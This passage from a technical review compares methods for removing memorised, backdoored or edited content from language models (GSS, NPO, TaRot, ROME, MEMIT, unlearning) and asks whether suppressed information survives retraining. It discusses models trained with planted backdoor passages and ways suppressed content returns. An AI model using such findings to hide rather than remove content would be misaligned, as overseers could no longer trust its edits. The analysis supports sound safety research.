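| Method | Numbers, noise: accuracy | Numbers, backdoor: accuracy | Wikipedia, noise: perplexity | Wikipedia, backdoor: perplexity |
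|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original | 96.98 | 96.97 | 56.87 | 63.15 |
| Unedited, rerun | 97.00 | 96.81 | 57.73 | 58.45 |
| GSS | 96.98 | 96.82 | 63.13 | 63.17 |
| Both, original | 96.98 | 97.00 | 51.83 | 57.91 |
| Both, rerun | 97.17 | 91.36 | 51.63 | 59.19 |
| Extra, original | 96.98 | 96.99 | 51.74 | 57.59 |
| Extra, rerun | 73.22 | 74.63 | 52.00 | 63.60 |
| Clean, original | 87.79 | 77.62 | 74.83 | 79.93 |
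| Clean, rerun | 59.66 | 70.71 | 70.41 | 77.19 |

In the rerun, fine-tuning on both sets preserved performance better than GSS in three of the four settings, although the difference was tiny on noisy number sequences. GSS was better on backdoored number sequences, with 96.82 per cent accuracy compared with 91.36 per cent for fine-tuning. But the same kind of fine-tuning reached 97.00 per cent in the original experiment, so GSS's advantage may come from how Zhang and colleagues ran the baseline.

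The results for Extra strengthen that suspicion. More training on ordinary data should do little harm to a model that already handles such data well, yet accuracy on noisy number sequences fell to 73.22 per cent in the rerun, compared with 96.98 per cent in the original. Too high a learning rate could cause such a drop.

Part of fine-tuning's advantage on Wikipedia text probably comes from training on the ordinary text five more times, which would improve the models' predictions in general, independently of suppression. That would explain why perplexity was sometimes lower after fine-tuning than before.

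Clean fine-tuning comes closest to training on few examples, because the planted passages made up only a small part of the data. It did the most damage, which supports the argument that training on a narrow set causes forgetting. Adding ordinary data prevented most of that damage, just as adding unchanged facts helped Gangadhar and Stratos. Much of the problem with fine-tuning on a few examples may therefore come from leaving out ordinary data.

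Both successful variants used the ordinary training data and a correct version of every planted passage, which a developer may not have. A private telephone number, for example, has no correct version, although a developer could train the model on an invented one.

Planted noise may also be easier to suppress than real text. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) found in a controlled experiment that memorised sequences resembling natural text became entangled with general language ability, which made them hard to remove after training.

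### Time and cost

Sakarvadia and colleagues rank fine-tuning below methods that find and delete neurons or weights, and above regularisers, which alter the original training to discourage memorisation. They found the regularisers slow and unreliable. One, which penalises large singular values, cut recitation of noisy number sequences from 34.73 to 0.05 per cent with little loss of accuracy, but it added four hours to training and left recitation of backdoored sequences at 99.81 per cent.

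Sakarvadia and colleagues favoured deletion over fine-tuning because it was faster, not because it gave better results. For Wikipedia models with backdoor passages, fine-tuning on both sets took about an hour, while BalancedSubnet, their best deletion method, took 15 minutes. Both eliminated recitation, but perplexity was 57.91 after fine-tuning and 71.86 after BalancedSubnet. For a model that many people will use, the lower perplexity could easily justify the extra 45 minutes. Fine-tuning would take much longer on a large model, and Sakarvadia and colleagues didn't test it on Pythia.

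Zhang and colleagues report an even larger time difference on noisy number sequences. They list 0.001 seconds for GSS and 28.45 seconds for fine-tuning on both sets, a ratio of more than 28,000. As with their Pythia times, the table's caption and the main text are inconsistent about whether these figures cover the whole pipeline or only inference.

The comparison is unfair on either reading. The GSS figure is again probably too short to include calibration. If the figures cover only inference, fine-tuning should add no time, because a fine-tuned model generates text in the same way as the original. GSS adds a small calculation at every token. A fair comparison would report the one-off setup time and the time per generated token separately.

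### Unlearning with NPO

Gradient ascent, the form of fine-tuning that pushes a model away from unwanted text, lowers the text's probability without limit. NPO (negative preference optimisation) reduces the push as the text becomes less likely. If $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to a passage and $p_0$ the probability from a frozen copy of the original, NPO multiplies the gradient by

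$$\frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta+p_0^\beta}.$$

This factor starts at 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, it falls to about 0.24 when the passage has become 500 million times less likely.

In the TinyMem tests, NPO reduced recitation to almost zero but badly damaged the models. Accuracy on number sequences fell to 27.26 per cent with noise and 4.88 per cent with backdoors, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose to 229 and 858 respectively. GSS did far better in all four settings.

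The NPO settings did little to protect performance on the retain set, though. Training stopped early only if the loss on that set rose above three times its initial value. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so tripling the loss cubes the perplexity. For a Wikipedia model with an initial perplexity of 58, the rule would allow perplexity to reach about 195,000.

Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, varying the strength of each method, including the learning rate for unlearning. GSS preserved performance well but couldn't reduce recitation as much as the strongest alternatives. On dialogue data, the unlearning methods reduced recitation more than GSS but also lowered performance more.

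### Steering and LoRA with few examples

Comparisons of activation steering with LoRA come closer to measuring data efficiency. *Don't Lose Focus* varies the number of examples used to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or to train LoRA. At every sample size, steering scored higher than LoRA on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Steering also reduced performance less on four general benchmarks. The paper presents LoRA as a reference point, not an exhaustive test of fine-tuning, so better LoRA settings might narrow the gap.

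Other comparisons give the two methods different information. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), fine-tuning and steering draw on the same dataset, but fine-tuning uses only examples that show the wanted behaviour, while steering vectors normally also depend on examples that lack it. Fine-tuning on both preferred and rejected answers would be a closer match.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with LoRA on 11 tasks. The steering methods use one dataset to find the steering vector and another to set its strength, while LoRA trains only on the second. Each task has 50 test prompts, so a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A small difference on a single task is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

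Training fewer parameters doesn't by itself reduce the number of examples needed. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives LoRA only a middling rating for data efficiency, because the standard version needs about as much training data as full fine-tuning. Similarly, TaRot's small number of angles doesn't by itself show that it needs few examples.

TruthfulQA measures a broad tendency, which steering may be able to change with a single direction in the activations. Memorised passages have less in common with one another, so steering's lead on TruthfulQA may not extend to suppressing them.

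### When to use each approach

Fine-tuning is the better choice when a developer has enough memory for backpropagation and ordinary text to train on alongside the corrections. It especially suits changing thousands of facts, provided the developer trains the model on them together. It can also add knowledge, which TaRot can't. Fine-tuning with LoRA is reversible, because removing the added matrices restores the original model.

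TaRot is worth trying when only a handful of labelled examples are available and the model already seems to have the required ability. It also suits a machine with enough memory to run the model but not to train it, although evolution strategies have the same advantage. If memory allows, the developer should try LoRA on the same examples with several learning rates. The developer should hold back some examples to test both methods, because either can make the model worse.

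Editing by formula is most useful for a small, well-defined change. ROME can replace a single fact without hundreds of thousands of training examples, and OVE can suppress a known passage if its settings suit the model. If nobody knows which passages the model has memorised, the K-FAC edit is more suitable, as long as the developer can accept worse arithmetic and recall of rare facts.

GSS is an option when partial suppression is enough and the developer controls the computer that runs the model. It needs a suitable reference model. Its side effects varied widely between models, so it also needs a test on ordinary text similar to what users will enter. If the developer also plans to fine-tune the model for another purpose, it is safer to do that before calibrating GSS or making any other edit.

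## Whether an edited association is gone or only hidden

A model can change its answer without losing the old one, because the answer depends only on which token scores highest. Suppose "Paris" and "New York" are the only plausible answers to a question about the Eiffel Tower, with scores of 10 and 4. An edit that raises "New York" to 12 changes the answer but leaves intact everything in the model that produced the score of 10 for "Paris", which still has a probability of about 12 per cent.

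Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal for a single fact. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after the edit. The edit has removed the information if

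$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the edited weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation in training. Calculating this for a real language model is impractical, so researchers use tests that can detect surviving information but can't prove its absence.

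### Tests beyond the usual answer

The easiest test is to generate more outputs, as Hakimi and colleagues do with 21 continuations per passage. Another is to rephrase the question, which can show whether an edit affected the fact or only one way of stating it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that standard unlearning suppressed the usual sentence pattern of an answer much more than the name the sentence should contain.

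Researchers can also compare a model's internal vectors before and after an edit. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) did this for the same inputs in five languages. Each input's vectors before and after unlearning stayed almost parallel through the first two thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changes how the model produces its output and leaves the knowledge largely intact. This is plausible, but a vector encodes much more than one fact, so it could stay almost the same even if the model had lost that fact.

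A classifier trained to read the fact from the vectors is more specific. But if it finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, because such classifiers can fail on models that still contain the information, as Deeb and Roger note.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the problem in small networks that output which attributes an input has. Suppressing the output for one attribute leaves that attribute encoded, because the encoder is kept fixed. The paper counts the attribute as recovered only if the restored output distinguishes inputs that have it from inputs that don't. By the same standard, a language model that answered "Paris" to every question about a location would not have recovered the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

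Edited content can survive in forms that standard tests miss. In the most demanding test, researchers briefly fine-tune the edited model on other material and check whether the suppressed content returns. Shankar and colleagues point out that suppressing an output protects only against people who can only prompt the model under standard conditions, whereas true forgetting would also protect against someone with the weights.

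### One mask for many ROME and MEMIT edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite facts or only suppress them. A typical edit makes the model answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They trained a mask that deletes some of the weights in an edited matrix. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while deleting few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

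The same mask had to work for every edit. For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained it on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they trained it on a batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on another 1,000. The table gives the results on the test edits. An edit counts as reversed if the original answer was more probable than the new one after masking. Before masking, this was true of at most 7.2 per cent of edits.

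| Method | Model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Edits reversed | Top prediction matches the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The new facts involve the same ten relations (such as a person's native language) as the training facts and have only about 200 different original answers, so the mask could have learned to favour common answers. However, on ten relations absent from its training, the ROME mask still reversed 77 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama-3.2. Most of the restored answers therefore probably came from information still in the edited model.

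That information need not be in the edited matrix. With $q=C^{-1}k_*$, the ROME formula can be rewritten as

$$\widehat W=W\Big(I-\frac{k_*q^\top}{q^\top k_*}\Big)+\frac{v_*q^\top}{q^\top k_*}.$$

The first term is zero for the key $k_*$, so ROME overwrites the matrix's old response to that key, $Wk_*$, except for any part that the new value $v_*$ repeats. But the original fact probably survives in other layers, or in the matrix's responses to slightly different keys.

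Holmov and colleagues argue that the edits work through "overattention", in which the edited layer writes an amplified signal to the residual stream and later attention layers use it instead of retrieving the original fact. Before a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 0.13 to the score of the original answer, which had an average probability of 0.045. After the edit, it contributed 4.55 to the score of the new answer, which had an average probability of 0.87. In Llama-3.2, the signal grew only modestly at the edited layer, but the contributions from attention rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. The mask largely removed these increases but had much less effect on the later MLP layers, which the researchers believe still process the original fact.

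Part of this pattern would appear after any successful edit. ROME changes the vector at the subject, "Marie Curie", but the model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt, and only attention moves information between positions. Attention would therefore have to carry a stronger signal for "krypton" even if the edit had completely erased "radium".

Measurements of the attention weights are better evidence. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-J attends too much to the edited subject after a ROME edit. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in New York, for example, the model tended to give "New York" as the tower's colour. On questions about other attributes of an edited subject, the model preferred the correct answer in 12 per cent of cases, down from 80 per cent before editing.

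Wang and colleagues then put the original model's attention weights back into ten consecutive layers. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent in one kind of test and more than eightfold in another. These edits therefore do cause excess attention, but the experiment measured damage to other facts and did not test whether the edited fact survived.

In a final test, Holmov and colleagues kept their mask active while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that edits need the masked weights to succeed, but more than a third succeeded without them. Any mask that deletes part of what ROME writes should cause some failures, so a random mask of the same size would be a useful control.

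### Superficial editing

An edited model can also return to its old answer without any further change to its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary question but the old one in certain contexts. They tested seven editing methods, including fine-tuning, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every method scored at least 94 per cent on ordinary questions. When text related to the old answer came before the question, the model gave the old answer in 29 to 73 per cent of cases.

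These figures are higher than the overall rate at which edits fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that already fitted their definition. The added text also contains the old answer, so the model may sometimes copy it from the prompt instead of recalling it.

To find what produces the old answer, the researchers applied the unembedding to each attention head's output at the last token. A few heads in the later layers strongly favoured the old answer. The researchers then used singular value decomposition to write each head's output as a sum of fixed directions $u_i$:

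$$W_O^{(h)}x=\sum_i \lambda_i u_i .$$

The input $x$ determines only the amounts $\lambda_i$. Xie and colleagues selected the 10 per cent of directions that most supported the old answer. In four of the six heads they list for ROME, these directions alone put the old answer among the top five tokens in 63 to 73 per cent of cases, and the new answer in less than 5 per cent.

To test causation, they set the selected heads or directions to zero and reran the model on prompts that had brought back the old answer. The table gives average probabilities for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits.

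| Part set to zero | Old answer: before | After | New answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 57.2% | 35.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
| Top 5% of directions | 61.4% | 52.8% | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Top 10% of directions | 61.4% | 48.6% | 16.1% | 22.7% |

The selected heads clearly help to produce the old answer, and the result was the same in two Qwen models and with MEMIT. But the old answer stayed more probable than the new one, so other parts of the model must contribute too. The test also can't show whether a head retrieves a stored fact or copies a name from the prompt. Adding text about an unrelated wrong answer to the prompt would help tell these apart, because heads that only copy should then favour that answer.

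Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after unlearning. When the supposedly forgotten answer returned, removing the top 10 per cent of directions lowered its probability from 54 to 29 per cent.

Late attention layers promote the new answer in Holmov and colleagues' experiments and the old one in Xie and colleagues' experiments. These findings are compatible because attention can carry either answer to the end of the prompt, depending on the context. Neither study shows where the model stores the original fact.

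### What follows from the mathematics

For some edits, we can tell from the formula alone whether the edit removes information from the weights. An edit discards information only if it can turn two different original models into the same edited model. If it can't, the edited weights and the edit's settings together determine the original weights.

| Edit | What the mathematics shows | What needs an experiment |
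|---|---|---|
| GSS and other run-time changes | The weights still contain everything | How well suppression works while the correction is on |
| TaRot | The inverse rotation restores $W_O$ exactly, apart from rounding | Whether the rotation weakens a particular association |
| OVE | A single change to a neuron normally discards nothing | Whether the passage returns after retraining |
| ROME | One matrix loses its old response to one key, except for what $v_*$ repeats | Whether the fact survives elsewhere |
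| K-FAC edit | The edited matrices lose the deleted components | Whether other matrices hold the same content |
| Fine-tuning | No general guarantee either way | Whether the content returns after retraining |

Run-time corrections and the rotation that Singh and colleagues use are therefore fully reversible, and a single OVE edit almost always is too. The edit shifts a neuron's output vector along one direction, set by the target token. If the neuron originally promoted the token, the edit can turn two different vectors into the same one only when $c_t$ is exactly 1/21, where it cancels the neuron's support for the token. Hakimi and colleagues accordingly describe OVE as suppressing a continuation, without claiming that it removes the underlying information.

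The K-FAC edit discards information. Suppose two models are identical except that one component has a size of 0.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second. If the edit deletes that component, the models become identical, so the original size can't be recovered from the edited weights.

An edit that suppresses a memorised passage may not remove it from the model. In OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues edited only six of the 96 MLP matrices and none of the attention matrices, so the rest of the model may contain enough to reproduce the passage. They checked whether changing the position of the prompt brought passages back, and found both the K-FAC edit and BalancedSubnet far less sensitive to this than older methods. Testing whether retraining brings passages back would give stronger evidence. Permanently zeroing an attention head's weights leaves the same uncertainty, because other heads may do the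 same job even though the original values are lost.

### Retraining after gradient-based unlearning

No simple formula describes how fine-tuning changes the weights, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Deeb and Roger chose sets of facts that can't be guessed from one another and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. Since the facts used for fine-tuning give no information about the others, a large rise in accuracy on the others suggests that the model still contained them.

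The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. One unlearning method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set. Another, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activations on unwanted topics, and a third trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of major events, the unlearned models regained at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining.

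That percentage includes correct guesses. With four possible answers, guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 31 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would then mean regaining about 83 per cent of the accuracy above chance, so most of the information would still have survived.

The results differed for invented names and birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods. Since guessing alone could account for most of that 35 per cent, those two methods may have removed nearly all of the information.

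In the post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that an early version of the experiment gave the opposite result because some names appeared with several birthdays. He concludes that tests on facts added by fine-tuning can overstate how well unlearning works on facts from pretraining. It isn't clear whether the overstatement comes from the fine-tuning or from the randomness of the birthdays.

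Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining can reveal information known to be present. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent. But a failure to recover facts does not prove they are gone, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

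A comment on Roger's post raises the opposite concern, that successful removal might leave a gap which a little related training could fill. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) provides a relevant control in image classifiers. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forget set to about 50 per cent, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 50 per cent in a model trained from scratch without the forget set, so the retain set was not enough to supply the missing information. If the unlearned model had a gap that this training could fill, the model still held some of that information in the shape of the gap.

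### Facts with known connections

With ordinary models, researchers rarely know every fact that the training text contained or implied. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoid this problem by training models with 31 million parameters entirely on invented facts in an artificial vocabulary. In one dataset, every subject has two attributes that always have the same value, 0 or 1. The model learned facts about 170,000 subjects with 98 per cent accuracy.

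Each targeted attribute had a twin that always matched it in training. ROME changed the targeted attribute every time but changed the twin in only 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent, the twin kept its old value, from which the edited attribute's original value can be inferred, so the information was still in the model.

Fine-tuning could leave even more of an association in the model. To make the model forget the first attribute, Iofinova and Alistarh trained it to give the same value of that attribute for every subject. Full fine-tuning achieved this but left the second attribute almost unchanged, so the model still contained nearly everything it seemed to have forgotten. LoRA, especially at low rank, changed the second attribute more often.

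Some of this may be due to the fine-tuning data, which included unchanged facts about other attributes. If the twin was among them, fine-tuning trained the model to preserve it. The model may also have stored the two attributes separately, since it saw both in training. The experiment therefore shows only that the same information was still available through the second attribute, not that the record of the first survived.

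Another dataset contains facts that follow from one another, such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Editing a fact like Mary's employer, with either ROME or fine-tuning, almost never changed the related fact about where she lived. A developer who wants to remove a private fact would therefore also have to find and edit the other stored facts that reveal it.
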